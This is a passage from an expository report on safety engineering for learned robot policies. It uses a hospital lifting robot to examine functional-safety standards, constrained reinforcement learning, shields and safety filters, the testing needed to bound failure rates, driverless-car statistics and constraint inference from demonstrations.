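The tilt cut-off works the same way whatever reward the robot has learned, but the learned policy still affects *p* because it determines how often the cut-off is needed. Suppose the hospital retrains the robot to lift faster, and it now tilts too far once in 146 lifts instead of once in 14,600. If the belt and the cut-off work as well as before, a patient falls once in 73,000 lifts, which exceeds the hospital's overall limit of one in 100,000. The robot also now needs the cut-off 50 times a year, so the hourly form of the target applies to the cut-off. Each new policy therefore needs a new estimate for step 3.

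### Faults that were there from the start

The valve calculation covers *random hardware failures*, such as a seal that wears out or a circuit that burns out at an unpredictable time. The computer accounts for about 0.15% of the calculated probability of failure, but the calculation leaves out mistakes in the computer's program. These mistakes are *systematic faults*, which exist from the day someone writes the specification or the code and cause a failure every time the right conditions arise.

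Suppose the cut-off adjusts its limit to the patient's weight, and the program mishandles any weight above 200 kilograms. It will fail for every such patient, and adding two more copies of the program won't help, because all three will fail in the same way. This fault has a probability per demand. If one patient in 10,000 weighs that much, the cut-off fails for this reason on one demand in 10,000, well within its target. But anyone who knew enough to do that calculation would correct the program. The faults that matter are the ones nobody has found, so the conditions that trigger them are unknown.

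For this reason, standards deal with systematic faults mainly by governing how people develop the system. They call for precise requirements, independent reviews, particular design and testing methods, and records that link each requirement to the code and tests. The FAA, which calls this approach development assurance, accepts it for systems that are too complex to test exhaustively and expects more rigour where a malfunction would be more severe.

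According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft nevertheless allows developers to claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have met all the standard's requirements.

Ladkin, writing about the first edition, objects that nobody had shown that a given development technique leads to a given failure rate, and he sees no reason why the boundaries should fall at exact powers of ten. He puts typical safety-critical code at about one error per 1,000 lines and the best at about one per 25,000. Since developers usually can't tell in advance what an undiscovered error will do, he thinks they should assume that any of them could be dangerous. Level 3 allows at most one dangerous failure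 in ten million hours, and he knows of no evidence that the recommended methods achieve that. Confirming such a low rate would also take an impractical amount of testing. Ladkin reports that many thoughtful engineers consider these requirements beyond repair.

A safety integrity level is easier to defend as a label for how much care the developers took than as a source of numbers for calculating *p*. The level requires more effort on the cut-off than on the robot's display, and careful development very probably does reduce errors. But in the hospital's figure of one fall in 7.3 million lifts, failure data support the factor of 250 only for the cut-off's hardware. For its software, the factor depends on the assumption that a good process left no important mistakes.

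### Machine learning in the standards

Development assurance fits a learned policy poorly. Reviewers can compare a line of ordinary code with the requirement it implements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. Bragg and Habli add that the traditional approach relies on predicting a system's behaviour before deployment, and that these predictions can go out of date if the system keeps learning. BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems.

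The revision of IEC 61508 addresses part of this problem. Voting on the general requirements in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition, closed on 13 November 2026. The edition was still in development after the vote, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three classes:

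- Class I is software that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, and the draft applies to it directly.
- Class II is software for which those standards are not enough but suitable extra methods exist. The draft applies to it in combination with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- Class III is software for which nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The draft's software scope leaves it out, although developers can still assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs it.

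A large neural network that controls a lift directly could well end up in class III.

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that describes methods but doesn't impose requirements. TS 22440, which is meant to supply the requirements, was still unfinished in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, outlines the first part of TS 22440 in *Artificial intelligence*. That part covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

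The car industry has had a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses for urgent needs before there is agreement on a full standard.

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The FAA published a roadmap the same year that separates systems whose learning ends before deployment from those that continue to learn in service. It sets out a plan of work but does not give manufacturers a method for showing that a learned system meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

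For now, the hospital's easiest option is to guard the learned system with a conventional device, such as the tilt cut-off. Engineers can analyse the cut-off under the existing standards without understanding the network that moves the arms, as long as someone has identified the hazard and the cut-off can measure it. A cut-off that measures only tilt would not react if the robot pulled out a patient's drip line.

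## Which mathematical requirements limit the chance of failure in one episode?

A device such as the tilt cut-off works alongside any policy the robot has learned. Engineers can also build the requirement into the learning problem, so that the computer looks for the best policy among those that meet it. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost to each step of an ordinary decision process and sets a limit on the costs. The robot still tries to maximize reward, but extra reward cannot make up for breaking the limit.

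Suppose the hospital treats any tilt of more than ten degrees as the catastrophe, so that *p* is the chance that a lift contains at least one step with such a tilt. Each of these steps costs 1 and every other step costs 0. Write c_t for the cost of step *t*, counting from 0, and *T* for the last step. The discounted total for one lift is

Z = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γ^*T* c_T.

### Four ways to set the limit

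An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average of this total over all episodes:

E[Z] ≤ *d*.

A constraint on *conditional value-at-risk* limits the average over the worst episodes only, such as the worst 5%. If *v* is the total that marks off those episodes, the constraint is

E[Z | Z ≥ *v*] ≤ *d*.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong at all:

P(c_t = 1 for at least one *t*) ≤ δ.

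The strictest version is the hard constraint of safety engineering, which must hold with probability 1:

P(c_t = 0 for every *t*) = 1.

The table applies these measures to three invented robots, whose lifts all last several hundred steps.

| When the robot tilts too far | Expected cost, γ = 0.9 | Expected cost, no discounting | Average cost of the worst 5% of lifts, no discounting | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
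| At step 50 of every lift | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| For the first 100 steps of one lift in 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.01 |
| At the first step of one lift in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The first robot has the lowest discounted expected cost, although it fails in every lift. Without discounting, the first two robots have the same expected cost. This is why Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to expected cost, which treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. A chance constraint of 1% rejects the first robot and accepts the other two. It doesn't distinguish between those two, so a hospital that considers a long tilt worse than a brief one would have to define the long tilt as a separate event with its own limit. Only the probability-1 constraint rejects all three robots.

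*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and finds that the widely used software packages mostly limit a total cost, either on average or with probability 1. The limit is often well above one violation per episode. In tests by Eckel and colleagues, an agent had up to 50 steps to get close to a target without entering a forbidden zone, and the limit was an average cost of 5. In one version of the task, a standard algorithm produced policies that met the limit with an average of 3.32 violations per episode. The worse half of their episodes averaged 3.64 violations and the better half averaged 3.00, so violations were a regular part of how these policies behaved.

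### Averaging the right thing

Expected return, expected cost and *p* are all averages. In the case of *p*, the average is of the yes-or-no indicator *C* from earlier, so

*p* = P(*C* = 1) = E[*C*],

and the chance constraint is simply E[*C*] ≤ δ. A limit on an average can therefore be exactly what a safety engineer wants, provided that the average is of *C*.

An inferred reward usually estimates a single score that combines time, comfort, jolts and perhaps falls. Feature matching comes closer to limiting a specific failure, because it compares the robot with the nurse on each feature separately. If one feature equals 1 whenever the tilt exceeds ten degrees, and the distance between the robot's and the nurse's feature expectations is 0.05, then the robot's expected discounted count of such steps is at most 0.05 above the nurse's. But someone had to specify the event to create that feature,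 and could have used the same event to define a cost.

*C* is also difficult to learn from. The learner receives only a single yes or no at the end of an episode, which doesn't show which of several hundred actions caused a failure. Chen and Paternain (2024) explain in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting estimates of how to improve the policy are correct on average but very noisy, especially in long episodes. Researchers therefore tend to assign a cost to each step and rely on a mathematical link between the total cost and *p*.

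### When a cost budget limits *p*

Without discounting, Z is the number of unsafe steps in an episode. This number is at least 1 whenever *C* is 1, and it is never negative, so *C* ≤ Z in every episode. Taking averages gives

*p* = E[*C*] ≤ E[Z].

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, then *p* is at most δ. Wachi and colleagues prove this by adding the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, since that sum is at least as large as the probability of being unsafe at some point.

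The expected count can be much larger than *p*. The robot that tilts too far for 100 steps in one lift out of 100 has a *p* of 0.01 but an expected count of 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.01 by a factor of 100. A learner with that budget may have to give up reward to avoid policies that the chance constraint would allow. The expected count equals *p* if only the first violation in each episode counts, because Z is then either 0 or 1. The state must then record whether a violation has already happened.

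Engineers sometimes express the count as a share of time, which is easy to misread. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that being safe for an average share 1 − δ of the time is necessary but not sufficient for a chance constraint. A robot that is safe on 99.8% of steps across 500-step lifts may be unsafe at one step of every lift. The share alone guarantees that *p* is at most 0.1 only if it is at least 99.98%.

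Chen and Paternain propose a compromise between counting steps and judging whole episodes. Their learner earns a bonus at each step if the last several steps were all safe, and the bonus grows whenever too few complete episodes stay safe. They report that this method balanced return and safety better than either original method in tests with simulated balls and cars.

A limit on expected cost doesn't limit the cost of every episode, even when it holds with high probability. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a robot that has to stay safe while learning how its own body moves. Their method draws many plausible models of the robot's movement and allows only policies whose expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit under every model. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. They prove that, with probability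 at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot tries has an expected cost of at most *d*. This probability refers to the randomness of learning and of drawing the models. They also state that the result does not guarantee a cost of at most *d* in every episode.

Their guarantee's implication for *p* depends on how the cost is defined. They use no discounting, so if each unsafe step cost 1 and *d* were 0.01, *p* would be at most 0.01 for every policy the robot tried. In their experiment with a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle. Several gentle bumps can lose as much energy as one hard crash, so limiting the average energy lost does not limit how often the car crashes.

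### What discounting does to the budget

The first robot in the table tilts too far at step 50 of every lift, but with γ = 0.9 its expected cost is well below the limit of 0.01.

Requiring the limit to hold with probability 1 doesn't help, because this robot's discounted cost is 0.005 in every lift. Wachi and colleagues describe a way to enforce such a limit by tracking the remaining budget. After each step, the method subtracts the cost and divides the remainder by γ, so an unspent budget of 0.01 grows to about 1.94 by step 50, which is enough to allow a violation. Only a budget of zero avoids this problem. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that *p* is zero, with or without discounting.

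Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much protection is lost with other budgets. They give each step an allowance of δ/(*T* + 1). An unsafe step costs 1 minus the allowance, and a safe step costs minus the allowance. The constraint is that the expected discounted total must not be above zero. If γ = 1, the allowances add up to δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ and so is *p*. If γ is below 1, they prove that

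*p* ≤ δ + ε(γ), where ε(γ) = δ(κ − 1) and κ = (1 − γ^(*T*+1)) / ((*T* + 1)(1 − γ)γ^*T*).

The term ε(γ) comes from discounting and is at most δ*T*(1 − γ)/(2γ^*T*). The robot's early allowances count at nearly full value, while a violation at the last step counts only γ^*T* times as much as one at the start. A policy could therefore save its allowances and use them all at the end.

For a fixed episode length, the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. With 500 steps, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9999, it is less than 0.003. But Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with γ = 0.99, because discounting worked better in practice. Their humanoid chose an action 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, so each episode had 500 steps. With δ = 0.1, the error term is about 2.9, and the theorem limits a probability to about 3, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. For their drone,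 with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 115. As a remedy, they suggest dividing the allowance by κ. For the humanoid, this would make the allowance about 30 times smaller and the constraint much more cautious.

The evidence that these robots are safe therefore comes from the experiments. Mestres and colleagues first used the whole-episode indicator as the constraint, but learning tended to stall, so they switched to the cost per step, with a smaller penalty for coming close to an unsafe state. At each update, PPO, a standard algorithm, proposes a change to the policy. The learner accepts the change if it satisfies the estimated safety constraint, and otherwise makes the closest change that does.

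The new method was used to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. When walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, avoid leaning too far and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. It broke these conditions in far fewer episodes than a humanoid trained with PPO alone, and eventually earned a similar reward. For squatting, the new method was safer than two established methods for expected-cost constraints, and earned more reward than one and about the same as the other. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations matched the new method when the penalty was well chosen, but the right penalty varied a lot between tasks and there was no known way to choose it in advance.

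The drone had to reach changing targets while staying at least ten centimetres from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. It kept a low violation rate throughout training, with a return comparable to PPO's. The learned policies also worked on the real humanoid and drone without further training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of trial runs per update, and that the robots were safer than the loose guarantees suggest. The chosen values of δ still allow a violation in one episode out of ten or twenty. A hospital that wants at most one fall in 100,000 lifts would need a far smaller δ, and the learner would then almost never encounter a fall.

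### Bad rewards and bad episodes

Conditional value-at-risk appears in two lines of work on learning from demonstrations, but the worst 5% consists of different things in each.

The Bayesian robust optimisation of Brown and colleagues takes its tail average over plausible reward functions, as described earlier. The user chooses how much weight the tail gets relative to the average over all plausible rewards, which produces a range of policies from bold to cautious. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to complex tasks with continuous movements. The approach protects a hospital against having misunderstood the nurse. If the reward is known exactly, there is only one to average over, so the measure reduces to ordinary expected return.

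In risk-averse imitation learning, Santara and colleagues keep the cost function fixed and add the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to what the learner tries to minimise. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* requires the learner to do at least as well as the expert on a combination of the average cost over all episodes and the average cost over the worst ones.

The three policies from earlier that all had an expected return of 10 show what the second approach adds.

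| Policy | *p* | Expected return | Average return, worst 5% of episodes | Average return, worst 0.1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.001 | 10 | 6.2 | −189.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −8 | −8 |

Averaging return over the worst episodes distinguishes the policies, which expected return could not do. But this average mixes how often an episode goes wrong with how many points are lost when it does. B looks better than C over the worst 5% of episodes and much worse over the worst 0.1%, although B's *p* is a hundred times lower than C's in both cases. A learner with the wrong reward may also be avoiding the wrong episodes.

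A tail average can limit *p* if it counts violations instead of points. If the worst 5% of lifts contain fewer than one violation each on average, some of them must contain none, so *p* is below 5%. The tail average of the indicator *C* is *p*/0.05, capped at 1, so a hospital might as well limit *p* directly.

### Enforcing the limit while the robot runs

A learner trained under a constraint may still violate it, and may cause accidents during training. *Shields* and *safety filters* control which actions the robot can carry out at each step, both during and after training, and they don't depend on the learned policy being good.

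*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the robot a risk allowance for the whole episode. The shield first calculates, for every state, an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At each step, the robot chooses an action and how much of its allowance to carry into each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current allowance, and no amount may be lower than the shield's estimate for that state.

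For example, suppose the hospital allows a risk of 0.001 per lift. With a quick lift, a wheel slips one time in ten, and after a slip even the best recovery drops the patient 0.5% of the time. Slips therefore account for 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of the allowed risk. The other 0.0005 is available for the nine lifts in ten without a slip, so the robot can accept a risk of 0.0005/0.9, or about 0.00056, during the rest of each of those lifts. If the best recovery failed 2% of the time, a quick lift would have a risk of at least 0.002. The robot could then choose it at random at most half the time, and would have to use a lift with no risk the rest of the time. Massiani and colleagues showed that penalties cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk like this.

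Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy in the shielded environment keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the allowance, as long as its choices depend only on the current state and remaining allowance. This limits *p* directly because there is no discounting. The shield requires a finite list of states and the correct probabilities for every movement that matters to safety, but it doesn't require the reward. If the shield uses a one-in-ten chance that a wheel slips and the true chance is one in five, the risk from slips is twice what the shield calculated.

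Safety filters usually aim for no failures at all. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, defines a safe set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, however random events turn out. An action is safe if every possible next state is also in the set. A perfect filter lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one. They prove that a robot behind such a filter never fails during or after training. In the long run, the filter also doesn't lower the best return that a completely safe policy can achieve. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also within ε of that return.

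The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts inside the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. The environment must also follow the same rules over time, so a floor that gets more slippery as it wears would break the assumption.

Building the filter is the hard part, and each type requires some knowledge of the environment. A *model predictive* filter simulates the robot's future with a model of how it moves. A *control barrier function* starts from a set of states that engineers know to be safe, and slows the robot as it approaches the edge of that set. A *reachability* filter computes the largest safe set by solving an equation over all states, which becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. In tests with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues had more than 40 dimensions, so they trained neural networks in the simulator to estimate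 which states were safe and to supply a fallback action.

The first of two filters built from these networks relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It let some violations through, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The second filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following the fallback, and it allowed the action only if the car could still reach a state known to be safe. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods. Both tasks counted a stationary car as safe, so the filter only had to check that the car could stop in time.

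Stopping does not guarantee safety when a robot is holding a patient. If a wheel slip can make the robot drop a heavy patient whatever it does next, then no state in which it holds that patient is in the safe set, and a perfect filter would block the lift from starting. The hospital could accept that and leave heavy patients to the nurses. Otherwise it has to choose a small *p* above zero and use a shield or a chance constraint, which requires finding out how often the wheels slip.

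## How much testing does a failure-rate claim need?

The hospital can put an upper bound on *p* most directly by having the robot perform many lifts and counting the falls, but the number of lifts it needs grows quickly as the tolerated risk shrinks.

### Testing without a failure

A lift ends without a fall with probability 1 − *p*. If the lifts are independent, *N* of them in a row end without a fall with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is above some limit ε, that probability is less than

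β = (1 − ε)^*N*.

A hospital that requires *N* lifts without a fall therefore has a chance of less than β of accepting a robot whose *p* exceeds ε. Statisticians say that, with confidence 1 − β, *p* is at most ε. Solving for the number of lifts gives

*N* = ln β / ln(1 − ε), which is about 3/ε when β = 0.05.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tilt cut-off fails on at most one demand in 250 | 748 demands | 12 hours on a test bench, at one a minute |
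| *p* is at most one in 1,000 | 2,995 lifts | 5 months for one robot, at 20 lifts a day |
| *p* is at most one in 100,000 | 299,572 lifts | 41 years |
| *p* is at most one in a million | About 3 million lifts | 410 years |
| At most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | About 300 million hours | 34,000 years of continuous operation |

Identical robots can share the work, so 100 of them could finish the 41-year test in five months.

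The formula assumes that the test lifts have the same mix of patients, beds and floors as future lifts. A robot that drops one heavy patient in twenty will pass a test of any length on a ward with no heavy patients. The formula also assumes that staff record every fall. If they record only half, 299,572 lifts without a recorded fall support a limit of one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000.

A robot that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its *p* is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a fall, and if its *p* is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

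### What one failure does to the claim

A fall during the test doesn't prove that the robot is too dangerous, but it weakens what the hospital can claim. For a test that allows up to *k* falls, the formula becomes

β = Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *N* lifts end in a fall. One fall in 2,995 lifts supports a limit of about one in 630 instead of one in 1,000. A test for one in 1,000 that allows one fall takes about 4,740 lifts, and one that allows two takes about 6,290.

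The hospital has to choose the rules for passing before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 clean lifts but extends the test to 4,740 whenever it sees one fall, a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of those two points, rather than 5%.

Engineers will usually want to find and correct the cause of the fall. The corrected robot is a different robot, so strictly speaking its test count starts again at zero.

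### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight computer whose failure probability could be at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

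They also examined whether engineers could avoid restarting the count after each correction. *Reliability growth models* fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove errors, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight computer's target after 23 corrections. But later errors appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

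Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion the same year. Someone with no other evidence should give a system that has run for *t* hours without failing about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore good evidence about the next year but very weak evidence about the next 10,000 years.

These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing can readily check the tilt cut-off's target of one failure in 250 demands, provided that the bench reproduces the demands the cut-off will face on the ward.

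### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If driverless cars had a 20% lower death rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. The zero-failure distance is much shorter for less severe events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

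Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the 275 million miles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
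| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. That is enough for a strong conclusion, because three crashes in 271.3 million miles put the true rate below about 0.03 per million at 95% confidence, a seventh of the human figure. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

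Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of what is needed for 95% confidence that the cars do no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

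The comparison also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo also combines miles from many software releases. The combined record is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the latest release. At five million miles a week, a new release would need about a year on the road without a death to pass the zero-failure test on its own. Waymo therefore uses separate evidence, gathered beforehand, to decide whether a release is ready.

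### Evidence other than test runs

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines testing with what engineers already believe about a system, but makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that belief. Suppose that, after reviewing the cut-off's program, they are confident to degree θ (theta) that it contains no faults at all. They want to show that it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. In the worst case, a faulty program has a failure probability just above ε, because that is the unacceptable value that testing is least likely to expose. After *N* demands without a failure, their confidence in the claim is at least

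θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^*N*).

For a limit of one in 10,000 and a final confidence of 95%, the ordinary test takes 29,956 demands. Starting from θ = 0.5 reduces this only to 29,443, but starting from θ = 0.9 reduces it to 7,472. That reduction comes almost entirely from the initial 90%, which someone has to justify. Ladkin's complaint that nobody has linked development techniques to failure rates applies here too. If the program fails even once during the test, it has a fault, and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero.

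*Rare-event simulation* makes failures more common in a simulator and then corrects the estimate for that change. In the ward where one patient in fifty is heavy and the robot drops one heavy patient in twenty, *p* is one in 1,000. If half the simulated patients are heavy, 1,000 lifts produce about 25 falls instead of one. Each fall counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a fall, which gives the correct estimate of 25 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.001. Ordinary simulation would need about 25,000 lifts for the same precision.

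This works well when testers know which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues learned to predict those conditions from the failures of weaker versions of the same agent, which let them estimate failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with ordinary testing. But the estimate is of the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator omits the drip line or makes the floor less slippery than it is, running more simulated lifts will not reveal the error. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the search never tries some dangerous condition.

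Engineers can also test each layer of protection separately and multiply the results, as was done for the hospital's figure of one fall in 7.3 million lifts. Testing that figure directly would take about 22 million lifts, while testing the parts would take about 44,000 lifts to check how often the arms tilt too far, 748 demands on the cut-off, and some trials of the belt.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one excessive tilt in ten comes from a power dip that also disables the cut-off, the true rate is about one fall in 280,000 lifts, 26 times the calculated rate. A bench test with a steady power supply would not reveal the shared cause.

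Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions the same million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that two versions almost never fail together can take as much testing as showing that the complete system is reliable. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would predict a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. The true rate could be once in ten million hours, and testers would probably still see no joint failure in 100 years.

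When a backup is very simple, engineers can instead estimate the probability that it contains any fault and multiply that by the main system's failure probability. Whether the backup has a fault is settled before any demand arises, so this multiplication doesn't assume that the two systems fail on different inputs. Engineers still rely largely on judgement to estimate the probability of a fault, as they do in conservative Bayesian inference.

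### Why a bound on average loss needs less data

Brown and Niekum obtained an average bound of 0.94 on policy loss from a single demonstration, whereas a limit of one in 1,000 on *p* takes 2,995 trials and a way to detect the catastrophe. This comparison slightly favors their method, which also takes the transition probabilities as known. With those probabilities and a definition of a fall, an engineer could calculate *p* without any trials.

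But calculating *p* requires a much more accurate model. Suppose a wheel locks once in 10,000 lifts, the patient then always falls, and the model omits this. If a fall lowers the return by 107 points, as in the earlier example, the omission changes the expected return by about 0.01, which hardly affects a certificate of 0.9. But the robot's *p* is at least ten times the hospital's limit of one in 100,000. Real trials are expensive largely because they check for rare events that the model may leave out.

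### Carrying a test result over to a new policy

The hospital will probably want to improve the robot after testing it, but the new policy will have no test record. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives an upper bound on the new policy's failure probability before it runs, without using a model of the environment.

The method starts with a *base policy* that is fairly safe and somewhat random. Engineers run it for many episodes and use the formula for *k* failures to find a limit, ε_base, on its failure probability. They then choose a number α of at least 1. In every state, the new policy may give any action at most α times the probability that the base policy gives it. If the base policy lifts quickly 20% of the time and α = 1.1, the new policy may lift quickly at most 22% of the time. The new policy cannot take an action that the base policy never takes.

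An episode's probability is a product, and changing the policy changes only the action probabilities in it. Each rises by a factor of at most α, so an episode of *T* steps becomes at most α^*T* times as likely. This holds for every episode that contains a failure, and adding them all up gives

ε_new = ε_base × α^*T*.

Over 100 steps, α = 1.01 multiplies the limit by about 2.7 and α = 1.1 multiplies it by about 13,800. To keep the new policy's limit at one fall in 100,000 lifts, the hospital would have to test the base policy without a fall for about 810,000 lifts if α = 1.01 and about 4.1 billion if α = 1.1. Over 500 steps, even α = 1.01 multiplies the limit by about 145.

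At each step, the robot replaces the new policy's choice with the closest one the rule permits. For continuous movements, Cloete and colleagues use policies that draw each movement from a bell curve. The permitted curve can have a slightly different centre from the base policy's curve but must be narrower, so a base policy with little randomness leaves almost no room for improvement. The robot also follows the permitted version during training, so the limit holds then too.

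They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. About 10,000 episodes gave ε_base = 0.009 at a confidence of 99.99999%. Zero failures would have given 0.0016, so the base policy evidently failed a few dozen times. To keep *T* small, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21.

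The guaranteed improvement was small. At α = 1.12, the limit on the failure rate had risen to about 0.1, while the average successful episode had shortened only from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At about α = 1.25, the limit reached 1, so it no longer excluded any failure rate.

The measured risk rose much less. Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes at each setting and used the observed failures to calculate a new upper limit on the risk. For a policy trained under the rule, this limit stayed near 0.025 even at α = 100, where the average episode took about 12 steps. At such high confidence, even 1,000 episodes without a failure would give a limit of 0.016. A policy trained without regard for the hazard reduced the average to 11.3 steps at α = 100, but it failed far more often and its average path went through the hazard. The formula is therefore very pessimistic in this task, but finding that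 out required further trials of each new policy.

The result also depends on the environment staying the same, although the theorem can allow for some changes if engineers know how large they are. If a ward has twice as many heavy patients, a lift is twice as likely to start with one, so the limit doubles. If the wheels can slip at each of a lift's four steps and a new floor makes every slip twice as likely, the limit rises by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. A ramp that wasn't in the test could cause falls that were impossible before. No multiple of the old limit covers those falls, so the hospital would need a new test.

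## How are hard constraints inferred from demonstrations?

A hospital can limit tilts, count falls or build a shield only after someone has specified what the robot must not do. But nurses also follow unwritten rules, such as keeping wheelchairs off a freshly polished floor. *Constraint inference* is an attempt to recover these rules from demonstrations. It doesn't require estimating the penalty for a fall, because a hard constraint forbids a behavior regardless of the reward.

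The methods all assume that if a demonstrator could have earned more reward by some route and never took it, the route was probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is sitting on it. The training simulator contains no lion, so an agent that only trains there takes the lower bridge and gets eaten in the real world. An agent that also watches an expert can notice that the expert gives up reward by taking the slower bridge and, without knowing anything about lions, infer that something is wrong with the lower one.

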